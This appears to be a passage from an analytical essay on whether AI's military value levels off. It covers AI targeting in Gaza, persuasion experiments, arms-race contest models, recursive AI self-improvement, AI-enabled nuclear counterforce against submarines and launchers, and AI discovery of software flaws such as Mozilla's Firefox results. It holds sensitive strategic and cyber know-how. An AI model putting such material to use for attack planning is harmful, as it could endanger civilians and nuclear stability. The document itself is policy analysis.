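Israel's 2021 war in Gaza illustrates the gap between finding targets and attacking them. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli armed forces until January 2023, said in an interview later that year that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day during the war, compared with about 50 a year before that. On those figures, the rate of finding targets rose about 730-fold. Kochavi said Israeli forces attacked half of the new targets.

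Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham of +972 magazine that, in the war that began in October 2023, a system named Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time, or for about 3,700 people. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on each suspect before approving an attack. At that speed, one reviewer could get through the whole list in 26 working days. If the reviewer spent an hour on each suspect, it would take more than 4,600 working days. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts check every target independently.

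The officers also said that the army preferred unguided bombs for low-ranking suspects, because guided ones were expensive and in short supply. If their accounts are accurate, Israel got around two of the constraints in the argument by shortening the review and using less accurate bombs. This counts against treating such constraints as fixed, because a force can nearly always carry out more strikes by accepting more mistakes and more civilian deaths. But the extra strikes probably had less military value, since more of them would hit the wrong person.

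### Chance and deception

The argument about munitions doesn't rule out a perfect intelligence that wins with few weapons by outthinking its enemy. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a short essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) argues that this may not be possible, because armies learn to be unpredictable and even a perfect intelligence can't outthink an opponent who chooses at random.

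Suppose an attacker can advance along either of two roads, and the defender has enough reserves to block only one. If the defender tosses a coin, the attacker gets through half the time, whether a cadet or a superhuman AI makes the plan. Only information about where the reserves went would improve the odds.

Weisiger cites the German conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but if French and British generals had worked it out sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. An AI might have identified the same plan as the best available, but the plan would still have been a gamble. He adds that current AI sometimes makes unexpected basic errors, which a determined enemy would look for.

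Some events are also hard to predict for reasons unrelated to an opponent. Amodei gives the example of a chaotic system, in which small errors grow so quickly that even very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a related argument in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). He thinks AI might thicken the fog of war, because countries could use it to deceive sensors as well as to combine data from them. Many people expect the combined data to lift the fog.

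In a hypothetical contest, one side has 20 missile launchers and 180 decoys. The other has 50 missiles but can't tell launchers from decoys, so it destroys five launchers on average. If its AI learns to rule out half of the decoys, it destroys about nine. If the defender then doubles its decoys to 360, the average falls back to five. The better AI still helps, since without it the attacker would now destroy fewer than three, but it leaves the attacker no better off than before.

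However, chance matters less when a contest is repeated. Poker has hidden cards, bluffing and random play, yet in 2017 a program named Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. Suppose AI raises a force's chance of winning each small engagement from 50 to 55 percent, and that the engagements are independent. The force then has about an 82 percent chance of winning most of 100 engagements, and a more than 99.9 percent chance of winning most of 1,000. A slight edge might therefore matter much more in a war made up of thousands of drone duels than in one decided by a single offensive.

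AI can also improve the odds by gathering information, as the example of the two roads suggests. Weisiger accepts that an AI might make the battlefield effectively transparent, and he expects large gains against armies unprepared for modern war. He also thinks AI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin in cyber operations. But he expects an advanced opponent to develop countermeasures, as both sides in Ukraine have done with jamming and netting against drones. He also expects such an opponent to destroy so much equipment that resupply would limit what the AI could do. His argument therefore depends again on K, and it is strongest for wars between well-matched opponents.

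### Tasks with low ceilings

Some tasks may leave little room for improvement over what people can already do. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI far outplays people at chess, but think few real-world tasks are like that. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests, both of which have obvious military uses.

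Persuasion is useful for testing this claim because researchers can measure it in experiments and it doesn't depend on munitions. In a 2025 study of single messages, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 language models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten American political issues. Nearly 26,000 people took part. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns, and the leading models only slightly outperformed models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of the advantage of size disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether a message was coherent and on topic, as the best models' messages nearly always were.

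Later work by the same group suggests that this apparent task ceiling applied only to model size. A second study in 2025 tested conversations instead of single messages, with about 77,000 people. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI had out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

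Expert human performance was therefore not the ceiling for persuasion, at least in these experiments. The result doesn't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because the donors may have wanted to give to charity anyway. Weisiger doubts that any message could make soldiers or citizens act against their core interests, and he expects people to resist more strongly when they suspect enemy propaganda. An experiment in which participants know they are safe can't establish what a soldier would do after reading an enemy message.

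Even if there is a limit to how good AI forecasts can get, having many more of them may still be very valuable. If AI could match but never beat the best human forecasters, an army that once had ten of them could have ten thousand, enough for every battalion and supply depot to have one. The army would be much better informed even if Narayanan and Kapoor's claim were true. The gain would depend on how many of those battalions faced a decision that a good forecast could change.

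## The case that AI's military value keeps rising

The case for a plateau is based on what better AI would add to one force at a time, but there are three separate reasons to expect AI's military value to keep rising. First, AI may matter mainly as a lead over an opponent who is also improving, so no fixed level of capability is ever enough. Second, more capable AI may create new uses. Third, the value may stay low until AI can do something decisive, such as find an enemy's nuclear submarines, and then jump. Evidence for one of these arguments does little to support the others.

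### A lead over an opponent

Economists often describe a contest with the formula

chance of winning = A ÷ (A + B)

where A and B are the two sides' strengths. Suppose that two countries are equal in everything except military AI, and that A and B measure their AI.

| A | B | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
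| 10 | 100 | 9% |

If the rival stays at 1, the curve flattens much as the destruction curve does. Doubling A from 1 to 2 adds 17 percentage points, and going from 10 to 100 adds only 8. But a country that stops at 10 because more seems pointless falls back to 50 percent once the rival also reaches 10. By contrast, 400 delivered warheads would do the same damage to Soviet cities however many missiles the Soviet Union had. Counterforce is a closer comparison, since the number of warheads it required grew with the opponent's arsenal.

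Each country still has a reason to stop somewhere, because strength costs money. If winning is worth 100 to each and a unit of strength costs 1, both end up spending 25, and each wins half the time. They would win just as often if both spent 2.5, but neither could trust the other to stay there, because the best response to a rival spending 2.5 is to spend about 13 and win 84 percent of the time. The 25 depends only on the stakes and doubles if they double, so it is not a level at which a country has enough strength.

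The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that only financial and physical constraints limit the AI race between the United States and China, and he calls for arms control.

How decisive a lead is depends on the power to which the formula raises each side's strength. Squaring both strengths suits fights where an advantage compounds, as Hoag expected when similar forces meet. A two-to-one lead then wins 80 percent of the time and a ten-to-one lead 99 percent. If we take square roots instead, the figures are 59 and 76 percent. Nobody has measured which version fits AI.

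The formula also needs a unit for which "twice as much" means something, and Epoch's index doesn't provide one because its zero point is arbitrary. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and GPT-5 scores 150, so the raw scores would give Astra a 53 percent chance. But if five points correspond to a doubling of the length of task a model can complete, Astra is about nine times stronger and its chance is 90 percent.

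A shortage of munitions makes a lead in AI less valuable, but no level of AI is enough regardless of what the opponent does. If both countries have the same fixed munitions, and output follows the model in the previous section, even unlimited AI only doubles a country's output. That raises its chance of winning from 50 to 67 percent, and the rival can still cancel the gain by catching up.

### New uses

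One new use of AI can create the need for another. Land-based missiles take just under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. The AI policy researcher Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a government needs at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a reply, and that missiles fired from submarines near the country's coast could arrive in under 10. A program that assesses warning data in one minute adds little when the government has half an hour, but might be essential when it has 10 minutes. It would also be dangerous, because officials would have little time to notice a false alarm.

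AI might also speed up the invention of weapons in general. OpenAI researchers give a hypothetical example in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, then by 2040 it would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve new Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment, the class would face sensors about fifty years ahead of those expected at the end of its planned service.

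Pruet and colleagues list other fields where advances might change the military balance, including radar-absorbing coatings, codebreaking, and batteries that let drones operate longer. Any of these could open uses for AI that planners cannot yet list. In that sense the target list grows as the attacker improves, whereas the list of Soviet cities stayed almost the same.

But the tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and expert opinion on it varies widely. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote Narayanan and Kapoor, who suggest that AI might slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories, so that researchers keep those theories longer. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it.

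New uses are worth little to an army that can't adopt them. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, said that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on assimilating the technology. He compared an army that fails at this to someone who sits down to a feast with his jaw wired shut.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research is an unusual new use of AI because it improves the AI itself. In principle, each improvement could speed up the next. Anthropic has published some evidence that this has begun.

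The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of research speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human review of AI-written code had become the constraint. If writing code took half of researchers' time and AI did 80 percent of it instantly, research would go only 1.67 times as fast. That is in line with Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which reported Anthropic's view in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

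These reports show that AI helps with research, but not whether the improvement can keep itself going. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when it could. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a model needs to reach a given level of capability. Better efficiency affects further research directly, because past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find. It also affects research indirectly, by making the AI that helps researchers more capable. Progress speeds up by itself if

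direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent rise in another. Suppose the direct effect is 0.6 and the other two are 0.5 each. The total is 0.85, so growth fades unless companies keep adding researchers or compute. If the effect of capability on research rises to 0.9, the total is 1.05 and growth accelerates without any additions. (These numbers are invented, but studies of farming and semiconductors have found direct effects well below 1.)

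Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 percent, based on AI companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers. They conclude that the loops are not yet self-sustaining, but they think the gain has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

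Even 9 percent may be too high. The index rose 12 points from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, and a gain of 9 percent a point would mean that research productivity nearly tripled. Anthropic estimated its total speed-up at less than twofold, which would imply a gain of under 6 percent a point if the two figures measured the same thing. They may not, because engineers can become three times as productive while research stays slow for lack of compute to run experiments.

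The threshold of 1 also matters when two countries compete. Suppose one starts with twice the AI strength of the other, both put the same effort into research, and neither copies the other. The table compares them when the weaker side has quadrupled its starting strength.

| Total feedback effect | Weaker side | Stronger side | Stronger side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 2 | 67% |
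| 0.5 | 4 | 5.8 | 59% |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 23.3 | 85% |

If the value is below 1, the leader's advantage shrinks even though both sides keep improving, while above 1 a small lead grows into a large one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a value below 1, which implies that a lead in AI research should currently shrink unless the leader also has more compute or better researchers.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks AI progress is unlikely to stall because it has seen no flattening so far. The company expects efficiency gains to continue while people still decide the direction of research. In a further scenario, full self-improvement, AI would decide that direction too.

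Even if AI research did accelerate by itself, AI's military value might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. A model could improve rapidly at the narrow capabilities and slowly at the broad ones. An army needs the broad ones, and it also needs data from real operations, which a laboratory can't produce by improving its algorithms.

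### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Better AI might add little for years and then a great deal at once. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning against an opponent who sets traps. Suppose capturing a supply base looks attractive but leaves the attacker stranded twelve decisions later. A program that plans ten decisions ahead would capture the base, while one that plans twelve ahead would avoid the trap. Planning fifty ahead would be no better against this trap. But if the traps in a war vary widely in depth, the value of AI rises fairly smoothly as it plans further ahead. A large jump in value requires a single, very valuable task that only nearly perfect performance can accomplish.

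Destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can retaliate is the clearest example. Suppose that an enemy has ten submarines at sea and that one survivor could destroy most of the attacker's cities. If the attacker has the same independent chance of finding and sinking each one, its chance of getting all ten changes like this:

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten |
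|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Improving from 50 to 80 percent barely helps, while improving from 90 to 99 percent raises the chance of complete success by 55 points.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large AI lead might be able to undermine another country's nuclear deterrent by the mid-2030s. He lists six things an attacker would have to achieve at once, and thinks cost has been a bigger obstacle than physics.

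| The attacker must | What makes it hard | How AI-designed systems might help |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | The defender can fire before warheads land | Missiles on low paths could cover 2,000 km in 10 minutes, and software attacks could confuse warning systems |
| Destroy the submarines | They are very hard to find | Satellites could look for wakes and hulls, and underwater drones could follow the submarines |
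| Destroy the mobile launchers | They move and hide | The same radar satellites could find them |
| Destroy the silos | Each needs almost a direct hit | Missiles could become accurate to within metres |
| Stop the surviving missiles | Interceptors cost more than missiles | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors could wait in orbit |
| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Fallout could kill tens of millions | Small, accurate warheads could reduce deaths to tens of thousands |

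The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker has the cost advantage. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. Glenn Kent's finding that the Soviet Union could cheaply overwhelm American efforts to limit damage from a nuclear attack would then no longer hold.

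He expects costs to fall because aerospace companies mostly pay for thinking. At the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. He also cites star trackers, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. One can cost over $100,000, though its physical parts may cost only a few thousand.

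Pimpale thinks a surprise attack would be easiest in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. The attacker would still need a much better missile defence. By his figures, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success. If those chances are independent, the country would have to fire six at each warhead to be 99 percent sure of stopping it, so it could deal with only seven warheads. He envisages about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to prepare.

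The cost figures don't support the whole argument. Cutting an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction, but his article forecasts a tenfold one, which would only make interceptors as expensive as missiles. Even a tenfold reduction looks hard from the company accounts he uses. If AI did all the research, administration and sales for free, the two companies would still have 31 to 51 percent of their costs, so their products would be two or three times cheaper. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs by 68 to 80 percent. Cheaper components might make up some of the difference, as he argues, but he doesn't estimate how much.

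### Physics, cost and countermeasures

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, set out most of the replies in a March 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. They think AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence, though they stress that future technology is very uncertain.

Winter-Levy first notes that an attacker looking for submarines would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater also blocks nearly all radar and other electromagnetic signals, so navies depend on sound. Submarines are now so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other, and the oceans are getting noisier. Underwater drones can't travel far or communicate well, and the attacker would have to place some of its sensors in waters that the other side controls.

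Pimpale responds to the point about seawater by proposing to look for signs that reach the surface. Radar satellites can detect the wake of a moving submarine in certain conditions, and some lasers could find even a stationary one within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather. By his description, a submarine that stayed nearly still under cloud would escape both, and the attacker needs to find every submarine at the same time. He expects underwater drones to track submarines between sightings, but range and communication are then a problem again.

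Lalwani and Winter-Levy also doubt that missile defence can become cheap enough. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States might spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. Even at a tenth of that price, it would cost $350 billion. An attacker can add decoys more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors, and could also bypass the system, for example with a nuclear torpedo like Russia's planned Poseidon or with bombs smuggled in beforehand.

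Many of the defender's countermeasures need no advanced AI. A country can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, drive the real ones faster or play submarine recordings underwater. In a crisis it could attack the satellites. Better AI may also help the side that is hiding. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute suggests that underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine's signature, and that AI could insert fake images into an enemy's satellite feeds. The essay predicts that any lead in this contest will be brief and hard to recognise at the time.

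Attacking the command system might not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a strike if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

The attacker also couldn't rehearse, as Fearon pointed out, so its leader would have to trust a system that had never carried out such an attack. The system would probably repeat its mistakes, since a decoy that fooled it once would fool it everywhere. To deter an attack, the defender only has to keep the leader in doubt about whether it would work.

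The dispute is therefore mostly about speed. Pimpale accepts that defenders can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly, and that preserving the ability to retaliate is usually easier than defending against retaliation. He thinks the side with better AI could still respond to each countermeasure faster than the other side could think of new ones. But he thinks even infinitely capable AI would stop speeding up weapons research once people couldn't run experiments fast enough. Putting 100,000 interceptors into orbit would also give the defender years of warning, unless the attacker could disguise them as something else, such as data centres.

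Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search for mobile launchers by better analyzing the images and signals it already collects, and that the other side might not know this had happened. He notes that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and 1980s, when the Soviets were slow to adapt, though never good enough for a disarming strike. AI could create similar periods of advantage if it improved faster than governments could respond. He and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a jump to superhuman AI within weeks or months could change their conclusion, and that governments should take the possibility seriously even if they consider it unlikely.

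Overall, the replies make a disarming strike against Russia by the mid-2030s look unlikely. They are weaker for a country that relies on a few missiles of one kind or doesn't realise its hiding places no longer work.

### What the strategy papers assume about limits

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang see no point at which AI stops adding military power. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and treat it as a way to speed up all military innovation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI when the paper was published.

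They distinguish two kinds of advantage. *Subnuclear dominance* is superiority in everything short of nuclear war, and a *strategic monopoly* is overwhelming power that a rival's nuclear weapons can no longer check. One way to move from the first to the second is to make the ocean transparent, so that submarines cannot hide. Another, which Hendrycks raised on the Lawfare podcast, is for AI to devise a missile defence good enough to end mutual assured destruction.

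In their account, the limit on AI's value comes from rivals. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they argue that great powers would fear for their survival if one of them alone developed superintelligence, so they would stop a rival's attempt with cyberattacks or even physical strikes on data centres. Governments would need to know how close a rival is, and the Modern War Institute essay doubts that they could. In 1949 American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust, but nothing comparable would reveal that a company's AI had begun to improve itself.

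Pruet and colleagues consider two cases, one in which AI's benefits grow gradually with more computing power and one in which they jump. They don't predict where AI's capabilities or value will end up. If the benefits grow gradually, a country that is behind has little reason to attack its rival's AI program, since it would lose by attacking and could live with the consequences of waiting. If the benefits jump, waiting might be worse than war. Leaders who wrongly expect a jump might therefore start a war to prevent it.

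The two papers also differ in how much they assume. The argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* holds only if superintelligence would produce decisive weapons before rivals adapt, or if governments at least believe it would. Pruet and colleagues assume only that this is possible, and ask AI companies to help find out whether it is true. They propose measuring how much model output a country could sustain and how long a government would need to redirect that computing power in an emergency. Either measurement would help fill in the horizontal axis of a curve for military AI, but not the vertical axis.

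### Whether nuclear retaliation still limits an AI lead

If the replies about submarines and missile defence are right, a secure arsenal limits what a country can gain from better AI, much as Fearon argued. Winter-Levy's explanation, given to 80,000 Hours, is that between nuclear powers the side willing to run a greater risk of nuclear war has the advantage, and that is usually the side that cares more about the outcome. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have perhaps 1,000 times North Korea's wealth, yet they can't force Russia or North Korea to give up something it considers vital.

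A simple calculation shows how this limit works. Suppose that victory is worth 100 to the attacker and nuclear retaliation would cost it 2,000. The chance of victory comes from the contest formula. A war to overthrow the rival's government carries a 10 percent risk of retaliation, and a limited war over a distant island carries 1 percent. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Expected gain from the war | Equal AI | Ten-to-one lead | Unlimited lead |
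|---|---|---|---|
| Overthrowing the rival's government | −150 | −109 | −100 |
| Limited war | 30 | 71 | 80 |

No lead in AI makes the larger war worth fighting, because the gain from even certain victory is smaller than the expected losses from retaliation. In the limited war, a ten-to-one lead more than doubles the expected gain. A secure arsenal therefore limits the stakes over which an AI lead is useful. Below that limit, better AI may stay valuable as long as the rival keeps competing.

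The larger war would become worthwhile only if AI cut the risk of retaliation below 5 percent or greatly reduced the damage. Winter-Levy described a long-running disagreement about how much reducing the damage would matter. Most academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's warheads would achieve little, since the rest would still devastate the United States. American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. The steep start of the destruction curve supports the academics' view, because the first few warheads each do the most damage. But Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, found it plausible that a president would see an attack with five weapons very differently from one with 300.

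A country might also decline to use such an advantage. In the late 1940s, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it didn't attack the Soviet Union. American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and they did not want another war. The United States later lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite a huge technological lead, which suggests that the ability to destroy an opponent doesn't always produce the political result a government wants.

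Keeping the limit in place may become expensive and dangerous. Governments that fear for their submarines and launchers may build more warheads, let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or plan to fire on warning. Pimpale expects governments to start taking these steps before any attacker is capable of a disarming strike. A nuclear force that is sufficient today may therefore stay sufficient only if its owner keeps improving it, which may require better AI.

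Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so this limit protects them only if a nuclear-armed ally would risk its own cities for them. Against a country with neither nuclear weapons nor such an ally, a lead in AI loses value mainly when the rival improves.

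## Whether software vulnerabilities are a finite target set

Attacks on software don't use missiles, so better AI can make them more effective without a delay for manufacturing. Software vulnerabilities are also the closest AI counterpart to the list of Soviet cities. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something the owner doesn't want, such as read private files or take control of the machine. If a country's software contains a limited number of vulnerabilities, the value of searching for them should level off as they run out.

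### Flaws compared with cities

The first condition for a finite target set is a fixed total. Any one version of a program has a finite number of flaws, but developers keep changing the code, and new code brings new flaws. The list of Soviet cities also changed, but over decades.

The second condition, concentration, probably holds better for software than it did for Soviet industry. A flaw's value depends on the machines that run the program. One flaw in a popular operating system can expose millions of machines, while a hundred flaws in an obscure program may expose a few dozen.

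The third condition is that the opponent can't cheaply add targets. Nobody adds flaws to their own software on purpose, though a defender can set up dummy systems to waste an attacker's time. The bigger difference is that a defender can remove targets, which no government could do with a city like Leningrad. When a software maker fixes a flaw, the flaw disappears from every machine that installs the fix, so an attacker can lose a target without having used it.

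Attackers can also get in without exploiting software flaws. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, two of which were phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

The damage from a cyberattack can also be temporary. An organisation with good backups can restore its network, so a planner can't add up the results of successive cyberattacks as McNamara's staff added up destroyed cities. But a temporary failure may be enough in war. If an army depends on one program to pass orders, an attacker needs only one way into it at the right moment. The number of flaws therefore matters less than whether the attacker has at least one that works.

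### Sparse or dense

Security researchers have long disagreed about whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing ten flaws removes half of the attacker's opportunities if a program has 20, but almost none if it has 20,000.

Nobody can count the flaws that nobody has found, but the overlap between two searches gives a clue. If two people search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, then

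flaws found by both = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ total flaws

Suppose two people search the same program independently and each finds 20 flaws. They should have about ten in common if the program has 40 flaws, and usually none if it has 4,000. But some flaws are easier to find than others, and both people will tend to find the easy ones, so an estimate of the total based on their overlap will be too low.

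For a long time there was little public evidence about overlap, because people who find valuable flaws tend to keep them secret. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), the RAND researcher Ablon and her colleague Andy Bogart used a private collection of more than 200 zero-days to study how long they stay secret and how often someone else finds and discloses them. According to CyberScoop, they put the chance of such a disclosure at 5.7 percent a year for a given zero-day.

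The average zero-day in the collection lasted 6.9 years. The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter lasted a decade or longer and another quarter less than 18 months, and that serious flaws and flaws in widely available programs did not have shorter lives. This is roughly what we would expect if discovery were mostly luck. With a constant yearly risk and an average life of 6.9 years, 20 percent of zero-days would end within 18 months and 23 percent would last more than ten years. Rediscovery at 5.7 percent a year would by itself give an average life of about 17 years, so many zero-days presumably ended in other ways, such as through upgrades that removed the faulty code.

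Rare rediscovery is evidence that flaws were dense, but it could also mean that few people were looking for them. The difference matters to governments, which must decide whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for spying and attacks. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, American officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose one.

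RAND's figures describe a time when people did most of the searching. AI makes searching easier, and two searchers who use the same model will probably find many of the same flaws, so rediscovery should now be more common even if there are just as many flaws. A stockpile of zero-days would then shrink much faster. At RAND's rate of 5.7 percent a year, a government with 100 of them would still have about 75 after five years, counting only losses to rediscovery. At 50 percent a year (an invented figure), it would have three. Such a stockpile can't provide sufficiency, because its size depends on how hard the other side searches.

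### Why attackers may gain first and defenders later

Better AI helps both attackers and defenders look for flaws, so its effect depends on who gains more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses a contest formula like the one in the previous section to build simple models of a ground invasion and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered flaws. In both models, more investment by the two sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

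A simplified version shows why this could happen with software. Suppose a program has a fixed number of flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find the same share of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only flaws it has found and the defender has missed. The table shows the chance that at least one such flaw exists.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Program with 10 flaws | Program with 1,000 flaws |
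|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | More than 99.9% |
| 10% | 61% | More than 99.9% |
| 50% | 94% | More than 99.9% |
| 90% | 61% | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | More than 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 10% |

With ten flaws, the attacker's chance of success rises as both sides search more, until each finds half of the flaws, and then falls. When neither side finds much, extra searching mostly gives the attacker flaws that the defender doesn't know about. When both find nearly everything, it mostly lets the defender fix flaws the attacker already has. The same happens with 1,000 flaws, but the attacker is almost certain to succeed until the defender misses fewer than one flaw in a hundred. The attacker's advantage therefore lasts longer when flaws are dense than when they are sparse.

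The attacker's success here falls back towards zero because the defender has removed the targets, whereas the destruction curve levels off at a high value. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggests that this pattern may help explain the effect of AI that mainly scales up what armies and hackers can already do. The pattern is less relevant to AI that invents new kinds of attack.

The result depends on the two sides searching equally well and the program staying the same. Suppose developers add 100 new flaws every year, and at the end of each year the defender finds and fixes the same share of all the flaws present. The number left eventually settles at 100 if the defender finds half of them, about 11 if it finds 90 percent, and about one if it finds 99 percent. New code means there will always be more flaws to find, but a good enough search keeps the number small. The defender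 can also check code before releasing it, and catching nine out of ten new flaws that way would cut each of these totals by a factor of ten.

### What Mozilla found in Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the web browser Firefox, has published unusually detailed counts of flaws that AI found. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* quotes its April 2026 announcement, which reports that a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws and a later search with the stronger Claude Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271. The second search found about 12 times as many flaws as the first, but would have found fewer if the flaws had been nearly exhausted.

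The two searches differed, however. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits the increase both to better models and to improvements in Mozilla's own software for directing the models and filtering out false reports. The increase shows that the first search missed most of the flaws, but not how many remain.

In 2025 Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month. In February and March 2026 it fixed 60 to 70 a month, and in April 423. Its breakdown for April gives approximate figures for the smaller groups:

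| How the flaw came to light | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models | About 37 |
| Other internal methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The flaws included one that had been in the browser for 15 years and another for 20. That fits RAND's finding that flaws can survive for a long time, and it means the April figure includes a backlog that Mozilla will have to clear only once.

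The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". As evidence, Mozilla said it had seen no flaw in the results that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If so, AI has so far sped up the search without revealing a new class of flaws. But the results would not have included flaws that only a stronger model could find.

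About two weeks later, Mozilla's engineers were more cautious, writing "We haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs". Their monthly counts stop in April, so the data can't show whether later searches found fewer. Even a falling count would be ambiguous, because a model may find all the flaws it can recognise while others remain. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used several models to look for weaknesses in a copy of one of its own systems. Every model found something worth fixing, and AISI noted that the models had different strengths. The best evidence of exhaustion would be a different, stronger model searching the same code and finding almost nothing.

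The 271 flaws were not 271 ways to break into a computer either. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low, but it doesn't usually check whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. Firefox has several layers of protection, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. If an attack needs a usable flaw in each of three layers, and each layer has an independent one-in-two chance of having one, the attacker has a complete set one time in eight.

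Layers also let a defender remove many targets at once. Mozilla had earlier changed Firefox's design to rule out one whole kind of attack, instead of fixing each example as researchers reported it. In Mozilla's logs, the AI often tried this kind of attack and failed every time. A defender who can do this doesn't need to find every flaw, so defense may be possible even when flaws are dense.

### AISI's simulated networks

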